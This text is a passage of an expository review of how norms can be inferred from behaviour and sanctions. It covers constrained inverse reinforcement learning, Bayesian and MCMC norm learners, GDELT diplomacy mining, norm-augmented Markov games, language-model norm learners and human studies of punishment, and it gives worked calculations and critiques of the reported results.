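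Yue and colleagues also tested the argument in four small grid worlds. They then moved the trained agents to versions of the same worlds where random moves were twice as common (10% instead of 5%) and the goal was worth 2 to 15 times as much. Agents with learned penalties entered forbidden squares, while the violations of agents with learned constraints fell to zero. However, penalties were quicker to learn, and the proven upper limit on the number of samples is lower for them by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. Soft constraints have a smaller advantage because a change in how actions turn out can offset the learned costs, but they still work better than penalties when the rewards change.

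Hugessen and colleagues had anticipated this reply, pointing out that a function learned as a penalty can still be used as a constraint if one finds a new multiplier for each new task. Yue and colleagues' experiment doesn't refute this, since they transferred the penalties unchanged. Liu and colleagues doubt that converting a penalty into a constraint would save any computation, because finding the right multiplier may be as hard as solving the original problem. That objection is about computing time, and Hugessen and colleagues still seem to be right that IRL can learn the function. Their critics are right that a fixed penalty is a bad way to apply it.

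Watching travellers choose between costs of 4 and 6 can't show whether they themselves treat the rule as a ban or as a price, because a ban and a penalty of 10 predict almost exactly the same behaviour. The learner has to see what they do when the detour costs much more. If they still take it at a cost of 20, any penalty must be greater than about 16. If they start using the shortcut, as a driver might break the speed limit in an emergency, the learner finds out roughly how much the norm is worth to them.

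## Bayesian inference of whole sets of norms from a population

A learner has to know what a traveller wants before it can infer a ban from their detour. Watching many people can replace some of that knowledge. Their tastes differ, but a norm applies to all of them, so a pattern that holds across the group probably doesn't come from individual taste.

Suppose that 30% of the diners in a cafeteria are tidy and always return their trays. The rest return a tray 80% of the time if there is a norm of doing so and never if there isn't. If one diner returns her tray ten days in a row, she may just be tidy, so her returns multiply the odds of a norm by only 1.25. If ten different diners each return one tray, each return multiplies the odds by 0.86/0.3, and together they multiply the odds by more than 37,000.

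Observing more people helps separate norms from personal tastes only if those tastes vary. If the tray rack stands next to the exit, all the diners may use it because they pass it anyway, and watching more of them won't show whether a norm requires it. The calculation also assumes that diners decide independently, but ten friends who copy one another provide little more evidence than one diner.

### How people separate norms from desires

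Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that ordinary people reason in much this way. People treat desires as personal and norms as constraints that everyone in a setting shares. In the model, an actor either complies with a possible norm or doesn't, and if he doesn't, a judge either objects or says nothing. Each has a desire of his own, and the norm is common to both. Tan and Ong compared three versions:

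- Fully connected: a norm changes what people want, and both the norm and the desire influence what they do.
- Joint effect: the norm and the desire both influence the action, but the norm leaves the desire alone.
- Desire mediation: a norm influences actions only by changing what people want.

Tan and Ong showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, Bailey can return a tray or leave it while Casey watches. In the other, Avery can drop some paper in the street while Darcy watches. Most participants estimated the models' inputs, such as how likely the norm was to exist and how likely Bailey was to return the tray if it did. Tan and Ong put the average estimates into each model and used Bayes' rule to calculate what an observer should believe after each action. They then compared the results with the answers of about 50 other participants per story, who judged those beliefs directly.

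Participants believed less in the norm after a violation and more again once the judge objected, as the models predicted. The correlations between the models and the participants were:

| Model | Tray story | Litter story |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires without norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms without desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

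Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, which has the highest average correlation (0.939). The correlations support that choice only weakly, because each seems to rest on eight average judgments, and in the tray story the favoured model did no better than one without any norm. Their better and more direct evidence is that participants thought a norm would change what Bailey wanted, and would make him more likely to return the tray even if he didn't want to.

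If people are right about this, methods that infer bans from the gains people pass up have a problem. Someone who has come to dislike littering passes up nothing by keeping the paper in her pocket, so her behavior gives these methods no evidence of a ban.

Each story in the experiment had two people, so it tested whether participants combine evidence from different roles, not whether they average over many people. Many participants were also sure of the norm before they saw anyone act. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the test in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no prior opinion about the norm.

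### A prior for every norm a grammar can express

Tan and Ong's participants had one candidate norm to consider. The Bayesian method that Cranefield and colleagues published in 2016 can consider many norms, but it needs a finite list in advance. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman replace the list with a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for building expressions in which each choice has a probability. The prior probability of a norm is the product of the probabilities of the choices used to build it.

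Suppose the grammar produces "no norm" half the time and a prohibition a quarter of the time. A prohibition needs a colour and a shape, each of which is "any" with probability 0.4 or one of three particular values with probability 0.2 each, and one of three equally likely zones. "Put no block in zone 1" then has a prior of 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3, or 1.3%. "Put no green square in zone 1" has a prior of 0.33%. (Only the half for "no norm" is Cranefield and Dhiman's figure.)

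Each extra detail multiplies a norm's prior probability by a number below 1, so short and general norms have higher priors. This also allows the probabilities of infinitely many norms to sum to 1. In Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar, an obligation can have a chain of conditions of any length ("after a red block goes to zone 1, and then a green one to zone 2 …"), but long chains have very low priors.

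The prior also breaks ties between norms that predict the same behaviour, in favour of the shorter one. A norm with a pointless permission attached therefore always ranks below the norm alone. Likewise, if the only green block on the table is square, the learner will rank a ban on green blocks above a ban on green squares, whichever is really in force.

### Searching by replacing parts of a norm

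A program can't score infinitely many norms. Cranefield and Dhiman therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, the kind of random walk that Shah and colleagues used to choose clauses. They adapted it from a method for generating computer programs:

1. Generate a norm from the grammar. The norm is a tree, with the whole expression at the top and single words such as "red" at the bottom.
2. Pick a random node and replace everything below it with a new subtree from the same part of the grammar. "After a red block, use zone 2" might become "after any square block, use zone 2".
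3. Calculate an acceptance ratio r. Move to the new norm with probability r, or always if r is above 1. Otherwise keep the old norm.
4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the first half of the walk, and count how often each norm occurs in the rest.

For a current norm θ and a proposed norm θ*, the ratio is

r = [p(obs | θ*) / p(obs | θ)] × [|θ| / |θ*|] × [α^irr(θ*) / α^irr(θ)]

where |θ| is the number of nodes in the tree. The prior doesn't appear because the grammar already proposes probable subtrees more often. The last factor is Cranefield and Dhiman's addition. A norm is irrelevant (irr = 1) if it explains the observations no better than "no norm" does, and they set α to 0.1, which cuts the weight of such a norm to a tenth. Without this factor the walk could spend much of its time on rules about blocks that aren't on the table.

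The likelihood has the same form as in the 2016 method, where p_nn is the known proportion of runs in which agents ignore norms:

p(obs | θ) = p_nn · p(obs | no norm) + (1 − p_nn) · p(obs | θ, compliance)

Suppose a norm permits a block in only one of three zones. If agents ignore norms in 10% of runs, a compliant run multiplies the odds of this norm by 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8, and a violating run divides them by 10. If agents ignore norms in half of runs, a compliant run doubles the odds and a violating run halves them. The learner then needs about three and a half times as many runs to be equally sure.

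A walk that is too short may miss the probable norms. The usual check is to start several walks far apart and compare the variation between them with the variation within each. The resulting statistic, R̂, should fall toward 1 as the walks grow longer. Computing it requires a distance between samples, which is easy to define for numbers but not for norms. Cranefield and Dhiman represent each norm by counts of the subtrees it contains and measure the distance between those counts.

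### The block-moving experiment

Their test used a simulated robot arm that had to move five blocks into three zones. Under the norm, after a red block goes into zone 1, the next block must go into zone 2, except that a square block may go into zone 3. They varied how often the robot ignored the norm, from 0% to 55% of runs, with three trials at each level and ten walks of 4,800 steps per trial.

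When non-compliance with the norm was at most about 25%, the most probable expression found was the true norm or an equivalent one. At higher levels, "no norm" was sometimes more probable than the true norm because the observations were too weak to overcome the prior, rather than because the search failed.

Cranefield and Dhiman also took the norm that the walks visited most often and generated 100,000 runs that complied with it. Precision is roughly the share of these runs that the true norm allows, and recall is the share of runs allowed by the true norm that the learned norm also allows. Precision was 0.92 when the robot always followed the norm and 0.82 when it ignored the norm 55% of the time, with a low of 0.77 at a rate between these two. Recall stayed between 0.88 and 0.98.

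The precision figures overstate the learner's success, because the norm applies only after a red block has gone into zone 1. If one of the five blocks is red, at least 82% of random runs comply by chance, so a learner that had inferred nothing could score about as well.

The walks did not converge either. Average R̂ rose from 1.05 to 1.24 as they got longer. The number of visits to a norm is therefore a poor estimate of its probability, and the walks are better understood as a way to find good candidates, which the learner can then score exactly.

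Giving up the finite list made the results only a little worse. On the older travel task, with 1,932 candidates and a robot that nearly always followed the norms, the search had 68% precision and 90% recall, compared with 65% and 96% for scoring every candidate. When agents ignored the norms 30% of the time, the search was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall.

### Duties between governments

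Nearly all tests of norm inference use simulated agents. In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) used real records from GDELT, a database of world events that software compiles from news reports. They took a year of dealings between governments, from June 2018, and grouped related events between two countries into 513,906 sequences. Each event has one of 20 types, such as "consult", "threaten" or "provide aid". The 1,640 candidate norms require or forbid one type of event, either always or after some other event.

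Nobody has a plan library for diplomacy, so Murali and colleagues trained a statistical model on the event sequences to estimate how likely each event would be without norms. For each candidate norm, they also counted how often governments had complied and how often a sanction had followed a violation, and used these rates in the likelihood.

Of the 173 norms that were more probable than no norm, 157 were obligations. The top-ranked norm was a duty to consult the other country. Governments fulfilled it in 22.5% of the sequences, and about 1% of the violations were sanctioned. The second was a duty to consult a country that has consulted you, with a compliance rate of 49.7%.

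As a check, they generated 58 artificial datasets from the statistical model alone. Adding the top norm worsened the fit to all 58 but improved the fit to the real data, so the real sequences have some structure that the statistical model misses.

That structure may not be a duty, since governments would be ignoring it more than three quarters of the time. Because the compliance rate comes from the data, a "norm" can fit well whenever some sequences contain consultations and others don't. The apparent duty to consult in return may be an artifact of how meetings are recorded, since a single meeting could enter the database as each side consulting the other.

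Murali and colleagues acknowledge that normal behaviour need not be normative and call for social scientists to examine the results. They are somewhat reassured that they found sanctions for every inferred norm. But they count any later disapproval, rejection or reduction in relations as a sanction, and governments disapprove of one another for many reasons. Among nearly 400,000 supposed violations, some would be followed by such a response by chance.

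### Norms in a game with several players

Cranefield and Dhiman's agents choose at random among moves that comply with the norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (also the Tan in Tan and Ong) instead assume that agents plan ahead for their own benefit while obeying shared norms.

They start from a Markov game, which is an MDP with several agents. The next state depends on all their actions, and each agent has its own reward function. A norm-augmented Markov game adds two things for each agent: a prior over which norms everyone obeys at least 1 − ε of the time, and a cost C(ν) for violating a norm ν. The agent then maximises

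R′ = R − Σ_ν P(ν | h) · C(ν) · ν(h)

where h is the history so far and ν(h) is 1 if that history violates ν. An agent that is half convinced of a norm counts half its cost. In practice, computing this over every set of norms is too slow, so agents either obey all norms they believe with at least 95% probability or draw a random set to obey, in proportion to their beliefs.

In the game, agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly if few are left nearby or the river is dirty. Each agent has a territory and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". A prohibition names an action and a result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's land. Obligations, such as the cleaner's duty to clean a dirty river, have time limits.

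Agents normally plan to maximize reward without breaking any prohibition. When something triggers an obligation, they switch to finding the best path to its goal, still within the prohibitions. If they have several obligations, they deal with them in the order they arose.

The learner uses the same planner to model the agents it watches. For each candidate norm ν, it calculates the value Q of every action as though ν were the only norm in force, then applies the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to these values.

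Suppose an agent can take an apple from someone else's land, which is worth 1, or leave it, which is worth 0. Without a ban, the learner expects the agent to leave it 27% of the time. Breaking a ban subtracts 1, so with a ban both options are worth 0 and the learner expects the agent to leave the apple 50% of the time. Each apple left behind therefore multiplies the odds of the ban by 1.86. Ten of them raise the learner's belief in the ban from an initial 5% to 96%, regardless of which agents left them.

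With 68 candidate norms, there are 2⁶⁸ possible sets, or about 3 × 10²⁰. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid scoring them all by using a mean-field approximation, in which the learner updates each norm separately and treats the results as independent. This requires only 68 small updates at each step.

### Thirteen norms where there were five

In the main test, a learner joined three experienced agents who obeyed five of the 68 norms. It accepted a norm once its belief reached 95%. The averages over 13 runs were:

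| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

After 300 steps, the learner had found about four of the five norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that model-free methods, which learn habits from reward without planning, need millions of steps. The comparison somewhat favors their learner, which began with a model of the environment and a list of possible norms that included the correct ones.

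It had also accepted about nine norms that nobody was following. Precision fell with more observation, which suggests that the problem was the likelihood and not just a lack of data. The number of active norms made little difference, since the figures imply roughly nine to twelve false norms with anywhere from one to five in force.

Some of the false norms came from states that the agents avoided for other reasons. The learner often concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The river never got that dirty, because the cleaner kept cleaning it. An agent subject to such a ban would also want the river clean, so the clean river counted as evidence for the ban. This is the same problem as with the tray rack by the exit, since all the agents share the clean river.

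Other false norms were weaker versions of true ones. A cleaner who must clean the river when it is over 30% polluted must also clean it when it is over 40% polluted, and the list included six such versions of this duty. Counting them as errors is a little harsh, because a learner that believes them will still behave correctly.

Overlap between norms causes more trouble when a learner updates the probability of each norm separately. Suppose agents keep passing up apples that are both on someone else's land and the last in their patch. Either a ban on taking other people's apples or a ban on taking last apples would explain this. Suppose also that each ban has a prior probability of 5%, and that the observations are 1,000 times more probable if at least one is in force. A learner that considers the bans together gives each a probability of about 51%, and gives only 2.5% to both being in force.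 A learner that updates them separately gives each 98%, so it accepts both. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan propose finding good candidates separately and then scoring them in combination.

The agents choose the best action they can find, but the learner expects them to choose noisily. This mismatch, which the paper doesn't discuss, may matter as much. If a move is worth 0.5 less than the best alternative, the agents never make it, but the learner expects them to make it 38% of the time without a ban and 18% with one. Each time they avoid the move, the learner's odds of a nonexistent ban are therefore multiplied by 1.31, and after 22 times it accepts the ban. A higher β would help, though nobody knows the right value for human demonstrators.

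The agents also valued apples equally and differed only in their roles and territories. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether differing tastes average out.

The learner's belief in one true norm, that the farmer must pay the cleaner in apples, reached only about 0.4 on average. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed. The learner took these failures as a sign that the farmer had no such duty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner should distinguish failing to fulfil a duty from not having one.

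This learner could in principle have done so, because it observes the farmer running. But it discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a payment 20 steps away is worth only 0.12. With β = 1, it gives a farmer who owes apples at that distance only a 50.6% chance of choosing a step towards the cleaner over a step away. The chase is therefore little evidence of the duty.

### Passing norms on and making them up

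Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans. Six agents of different ages played the game, three of them experienced at the start, and a child with no settled beliefs replaced each agent that died. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps.

Children had fewer chances to learn the obligations, because each obligation applied to one role and a child could watch only its parent in that role. The agents also drew a new set of norms to obey every ten steps. If an obligation takes three draws' worth of time to fulfil, an agent that is 80% sure of it has only a 51% chance (0.8³) of drawing it all three times and finishing. Each abandoned attempt gives the next generation less evidence, so that generation is less sure of the obligation and abandons it more often.

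They also put three learners together with nobody else to learn from. The learners still converged on norms, even without sanctions, because each tried out norms it half believed and the others took this as evidence for them. Many of these norms were useless. In 8 of the 13 runs the group came to believe that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted, and in 6 that nobody may move while facing east. (The paper prints these rates as 0.61% and 0.46%, but with 13 runs they must be fractions.) A sensible rule, that egalitarians should clean a river that is over 30% polluted, also emerged in 8 runs.

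Learners had wrongly inferred this same ban on moving beside a dirty river from experienced agents. In a group of learners, such a mistaken belief can become true, because a norm that everyone believes in and obeys is arguably a real norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this to the built-in cost of violating a norm the agent believes in. They expect agents to end up with better norms if they choose more strategically which ones to obey.

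### Language models as a source of candidate norms

The 68 candidate norms came from combining a few predicates and thresholds, and a real community will have norms that nobody thought to include. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the prior. Its suggestions would need checking. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) cites work by Haque and Singh in which ChatGPT invented some content and lost nuances when extracting norms from legal text.

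*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a language model with Bayes' rule. The model reads a record of an agent's behaviour and writes many short Python programs that might have produced it, such as a routine for patrolling a border. Each program predicts one action per step, which gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With five possible actions and ε = 0.1, a program that predicts a step correctly gains a factor of 36 in likelihood over one that doesn't. Shorter programs have a higher prior, as in Cranefield and Dhiman's grammar.

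In a grid world and a household simulator, this method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives, and it predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did. But Jha and colleagues model one agent at a time. A program such as "Wait for the green light, then go" could describe a habit or a duty, and the method doesn't test whether other agents follow the same program.

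In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) studied rules that two people share. In each round, each member of a pair chose one of six parking spots without seeing the other's choice. They got a discount for choosing different spots of the same colour and paid heavily for choosing the same spot. The 58 pairs could chat beforehand and devised rules such as taking turns in the cheaper spot.

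A language model read each pair's messages and early choices and wrote five candidate programs. Yu and Thompson tested the programs on the pair's later choices. The best-fitting programs matched 66% of those choices, compared with 4.5% for random choice and 56% for programs that trained people had written for some of the pairs. Testing on later behaviour is a good check because a program that had memorised the early rounds would fail. But if Yu and Thompson also used the later choices to pick the best of the five programs, 66% is slightly too high. The language model also had an advantage over most norm learners because it could read the pair's negotiations.

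They then taught three of these rules to 1,348 new participants. When partners had learned the same rule and could talk halfway through, 59% of pairs kept it. Among pairs who had learned different rules and couldn't talk, some settled on a simpler one, such as always giving the same person the cheaper spot. So people can also lose complicated rules in transmission, but talking helped pairs preserve them, even when the partners had learned different rules.

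A language model does worse when it also has to do the checking. Li and colleagues have newcomers in NormGym write down their current belief about the norm at every step. A second language model compares each belief with the true norm, and human raters gave its verdicts a median agreement score of 4 out of 5. The stronger newcomers' beliefs improved for about 50 steps, then mostly stopped improving before they matched the true norm, even though the newcomers kept receiving evidence.

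In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that a rule forbade agents to move within six squares of a member of another group. In that time, the other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. If such moves are three times as likely without the rule as with it, ten of them are enough to divide the odds that the rule exists by about 59,000. The model gave up its belief only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

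Wynn and colleagues found that language models similarly failed to keep track of the evidence. In one of their designs, a model reads members' messages, writes the rule it infers and edits the newcomer's messages to fit. The researchers check whether the edited messages satisfy the true norm. As in the community with "velmish", the models also copied habits that belonged to individual members. Comparing the members would have shown that these habits were not shared. If a rule requires a word and people obey it 95% of the time, the probability that ten messages from one member all omit the word is about 10⁻¹³.

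Wynn and colleagues also gave members habits that take many words, such as opening with a sonnet, and limited the newcomer to 200 words. Newcomers still copied the habits, ran short of words, and did worse at both the task and following the norm. With the strongest model, both scores fell by more than half.

Li and colleagues added a harder distraction to the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly, a harmless habit that every member of the community had. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. Averaging over the population could not have distinguished the two, because everyone did both and the only difference was that breaking the norm brought a red cross.

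## Sanctions as evidence that a norm exists

A newcomer who sees a sanction may recognise the disapproval without knowing its cause. If a waiter shouts at a diner, for example, the newcomer can conclude only that he probably objects to something the diner did or failed to do, most likely in the last few minutes.

A person can learn a norm from a sanction directed at someone else. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as socially caused information that makes an act less likely in a given context, and this effect extends to anyone who sees the sanction or hears about it through gossip. The absence of a sanction is evidence against a norm. If ten diners leave without tipping and the waiter wishes each of them a good evening, it is less likely that a tipping norm exists.

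### Searching the moments before a sanction

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, built a learner on the idea that whatever keeps happening just before sanctions is probably forbidden. In their simulated park, agents walk around, eat and sometimes drop litter, and a few of them shout or shake their heads at those who litter. The learner can recognise these reactions as disapproval but doesn't know the rule behind them. It looks for the rule in four steps:

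1. It keeps a record of what the agents around it did recently, for example over the last 20 time steps.
2. For each sanction, it picks out the last few things the offender did beforehand, for example the last three.
3. It counts how many of these extracts contain each action or short sequence of actions, and keeps those whose share reaches a threshold.
4. It asks a nearby agent about the remaining candidates one at a time ("Is it prohibited to litter?") and adopts those that the other agent confirms.

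The counting is a form of association rule mining, which finds things that occur together, such as products people buy on the same shopping trip. The learner counts sequences as well as single actions because a park's norms might allow one piece of litter but not two.

In the paper's worked example, the learner has ten extracts. Eating and littering each occur in all ten, and walking occurs in four. A threshold of 50% removes walking but leaves eating, littering, "eat, then litter" and "litter, then eat". Raising the threshold to 100% removes only "litter, then eat". In a simulation with 100 agents, the learner also suspected eating even at a threshold of 100%, presumably because agents have to eat before they have anything to drop.

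The learner counts how often people ate before a sanction, but it should also check how often people who ate were sanctioned. Suppose 100 people eat in the park, 40 of them litter, and punishers shout at ten of the 40. Eating and littering both precede every sanction, but a quarter of the litterers are sanctioned and none of the 60 people who eat and use the bin are. The learner misses this difference because it doesn't consider those 60 people.

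Learners in the simulation relied on asking other agents to find out about the ban on littering. Fifty agents never littered, 46 did, and four didn't litter and punished those who did. When learners could ask only the punishers, every learner knew about the ban by time step 91. When they could ask any agent who already knew about it, this took only seven steps.

Savarimuthu and colleagues argue that a newcomer benefits from watching before it asks about a society's norms, because a full list could be very long and a learner with its own candidate norms is harder to mislead. They concede that other agents could still lie about a candidate, and suggest that the learner could break the suspected norm on purpose instead of asking, and see what happens.

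### When the offence is something missing

The same group's 2010 method infers obligations by looking for an event that should have happened but didn't. In a simulated restaurant, the learner first separates customers' dealings with waiters that led to a sanction from those that didn't. It then finds what the sanctioned customers have in common, such as paying and then leaving, and searches the other group for longer sequences that contain the same events plus something else. If the customers who weren't sanctioned paid, tipped and left, the learner proposes a duty to tip after paying.

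This method needs two thresholds. The first sets how common a sequence must be among the sanctioned customers, and the second sets how common the longer sequence must be among comparable customers who weren't sanctioned. The second can't be too strict, because some violations go unsanctioned. The simulation had 25 customers who tipped and 21 who didn't. If waiters let half of the non-tippers go, only about 70% of the customers who pay and leave without a sanction will have tipped, so the method would miss the norm with a threshold of 80%.

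The learner also has to consider enough of the events before each sanction. When it considered only the last event, tipping was the only candidate norm in 5% of 20 attempts and one of several in another 65%. When it considered the last five, tipping was the only candidate in 85%. Looking back further than that didn't help, because a visit to this restaurant has at most five events before a sanction.

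### Forgetting a norm

Both learners repeat the search at intervals and drop a norm once they no longer find sanctions for it. In the restaurant, the waiters stopped punishing at time step 300. Agents began to drop the tipping norm at about step 400, and all had dropped it by step 500. The waiters resumed punishing at step 600, and all the agents had relearned the norm by step 850.

The park learner can also adjust its own settings. While the norms stay the same, it raises its threshold by five percentage points at a time and searches less often, which saves computation. If it finds no norm, it lowers the threshold again.

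In another test, agents and punishers moved between four parks. Two punishers objected to litter and two to eating. The last punisher left one of the parks at about step 463, and by step 560 both bans had disappeared there. When agents forgot each park's norms on leaving, an average of 47% knew the local norm. When they remembered the norms, the average was 77%. Remembering helps only if the norms are still the same when the agent returns.

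Dropping norms in this way has a serious flaw, which Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge. Sanctions stop when punishers leave, but they also stop when everyone obeys. A learner in a park where nobody litters will therefore forget the ban on litter and relearn it only after being shouted at for littering. To avoid this, the learner would have to count violations as well as sanctions. If people litter and nobody objects, the ban has probably gone, but if nobody litters, the lack of shouting is no evidence either way.

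### Weighing sanctions against silence

The Bayesian method that Cranefield and colleagues published in 2016 does count both. Its agents travel through a graph, and its candidate norms take six forms, three obligations and three matching prohibitions:

- Visit place n at some point, or never visit it.
- Go to n immediately after place c, or don't go there immediately after c.
- Visit n at some point after c, or never visit it after c.

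The learner gives every candidate norm the same starting odds, 1 to 2 relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms. After each journey, it multiplies the odds by two likelihood ratios, one for the route the traveller chose and one for the sanctions along the way.

The ratio for sanctions depends on three probabilities. The chance that someone sees a violation is p_obs, and the chance that they punish a violation they have seen is p_sanc. The chance that a traveller receives a punishment that has nothing to do with norms, perhaps from someone malicious, is p_pun at every step. Writing q for p_obs × p_sanc, the probabilities at each step are:

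| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) q | (1 − p_pun)(1 − q) |
| The step doesn't violate it | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

If there are no norms, no step is a violation, so the bottom row always applies. The likelihood ratio is therefore the top row divided by the bottom row for a violation, and 1 for any other step.

Suppose that people see half of all violations and sanction 40% of those they see, so that q, the chance that a violation is sanctioned for breaking the norm, is 0.2. Suppose also that 1% of steps draw a sanction for no good reason. A violation is then sanctioned with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208 if the norm exists and 0.01 if it doesn't, so a sanctioned violation favours the norm by about 21 to 1. An unsanctioned violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1 − q, or 0.8. It takes about 14 unsanctioned violations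 to cancel one sanction, so a norm can gain support even if most violations go unsanctioned. If one violation in five is sanctioned, every five violations multiply the odds by 20.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 8.5.

The formula uses only the product of p_obs and p_sanc, so the learner doesn't need to know each value separately. It therefore doesn't need to know whether people fail to notice violations or notice them and keep quiet.

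This calculation also distinguishes a ban on littering from a ban on eating. Suppose 20 people eat in the park, ten of them drop litter, and punishers shout at two of the ten as the litter falls. With the same three probabilities, the odds of a ban on littering go up by a factor of 20.8² × 0.8⁸, or about 73. The odds of a ban on eating go down by a factor of 87, because 20 people ate and nobody objected while they were eating.

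But this method works only if the punisher shouts immediately. If the litterer has already started walking when the shout comes, the learner will attribute the shout to the walking. The rule-mining learner handles short delays better because it uses the last few events. Neither learner could connect a speeding ticket to an offence two days earlier, an example Savarimuthu and colleagues give of their own method's limits.

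### Combining sanctions with the choice of route

The 21 to 1 ratio reflects only the sanction. The learner also has to account for the traveller's choice of a forbidden route. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, travellers comply with probability p_comp and otherwise choose among all routes as though the norm didn't exist. If the norm exists, a violating route is therefore only 1 − p_comp times as likely as it would be without the norm.

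With 90% compliance, a punished violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.1 × 20.8, or about 2. With 99% compliance, it multiplies them by about 0.2, so a punished violation counts against the norm. The learner is choosing between two unlikely explanations. Either the norm exists and the learner has met one of the rare people who ignore norms, or there is no norm and it has seen one of the rare punishments without a cause. At 99% compliance, the second explanation is more likely.

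In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set both p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99, so people punished 98% of violations. A sanction then favours the norm by 98 to 1, and an unsanctioned violation divides the odds of the norm by about 50. When 1% of travellers ignored the norms, a violation and its punishment together left the odds almost unchanged (0.01 × 98 = 0.98). At 30%, they would favour the norm by about 29 to 1 if the learner knew that rate. This may partly explain why sanctions made more difference at 30% than at 1%, though there were also far more violations to punish.

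They report that sanctions raised precision and lowered recall at 30%, though they say in their conclusion that sanctions substantially improve recall. Recall may have fallen because stray punishments make harmless routes look forbidden. As before, both measures compare plans, not norms.

They then compared their method with rule mining and with Oren and Meneguzzi's plan-based method, which scored zero throughout the later observations. The results after 20 journeys, averaged over 50 repetitions, were:

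| Travellers ignoring norms | Bayesian precision | Bayesian recall | Rule-mining precision | Rule-mining recall | Norms inferred by rule mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% | 45% | 5% | 8 |
| 30% | 67% | 85% | 5% | 1% | 16 |
| 60% | 62% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 17 |
| 100% | 57% | 74% | 0% | 0% | 17 |

Rule mining did worse as violations became more common, although it needs violations to learn anything. Each sanction adds more candidate norms to its list, until the list rules out every compliant plan. The comparison seems to have left out the step of asking other agents about the candidates, which would probably have removed many of them.

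The last row is the best test of sanctions as evidence. If everyone ignores the norms, people's routes provide no evidence of what the norms are, so the Bayesian learner's success must come from the sanctions. The result is impressive, but it comes from a society that punishes nearly every violation. The researchers didn't test what happens when most violations go unpunished, or when the learner assumes the wrong rate of punishment.

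The Bayesian learner's precision also hardly improved with experience. At the 1% rate, precision was already 63% after one journey, while recall rose from 43% to 96% over the 20 journeys. The learner almost always adopted the 18 candidate norms with the highest odds, although only seven norms existed, and about a third of its plans still broke a real norm.

### What people infer from punishment

These learners treat a punishment as a sign of a norm, regardless of how much harm it does. People seem to do something similar. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho et al., 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates disapproval, and in some situations they prefer the harmless one. The paper concludes that people interpret punishment as a message and don't simply respond to the harm it does.

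*Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* suggests that people punish partly to send a message. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each can cooperate with or betray the other, punished betrayal less when they could first tell their partner how they felt. They still punished it, though, so sending a message wasn't their only reason. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, people paid to punish unfair partners who would never find out, although they punished more when the partner would find out.

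How people interpret a punishment also depends on who imposes it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, asked participants to read about invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing something unfamiliar, such as "daxing", and takes away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". Before and after learning of the punishment, participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was.

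In this model, observers assume that an authority weighs three things when choosing a punishment: how it benefits or harms the authority, how much it hurts the target, and whether it fits the wrong. Observers then use Bayes' rule to infer from the authority's choice how wrong the act was and how much the authority cares about each of these things. They have to infer these together, because a harsh punishment could mean a serious offence or a grudge.

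The first experiment had 358 participants. Punishment changed beliefs about daxing most when the story described a just authority and left open whether daxing was wrong. The effect was roughly half as large when the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Radkani and colleagues write that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in that case, but their estimates suggest that it still communicated wrongness, only less well. When participants already believed that the act was harmless, they mostly revised their opinion of the authority, rating it as less just and more biased. Participants also saw an authority that did nothing about a serious wrong as biased, but in the offender's favour.

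Participants also learned more about the act when an authority punished its own ally than when it punished a competitor. After fitting the model to the first experiment, the researchers used it to predict how beliefs would change in two more, with 535 and 361 participants. For beliefs about wrongness, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the actual changes, compared with 0.70 for a simpler model that used only the harm to the target.

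In a fourth experiment, participants read about four harsh punishments in a row. Those who had been unsure about daxing but trusted the authority came to agree with those who had thought it wrong from the start. Those who had thought it harmless remained two points away on a seven-point scale, and the two sides now also disagreed by 1.7 points about the authority's sense of justice.

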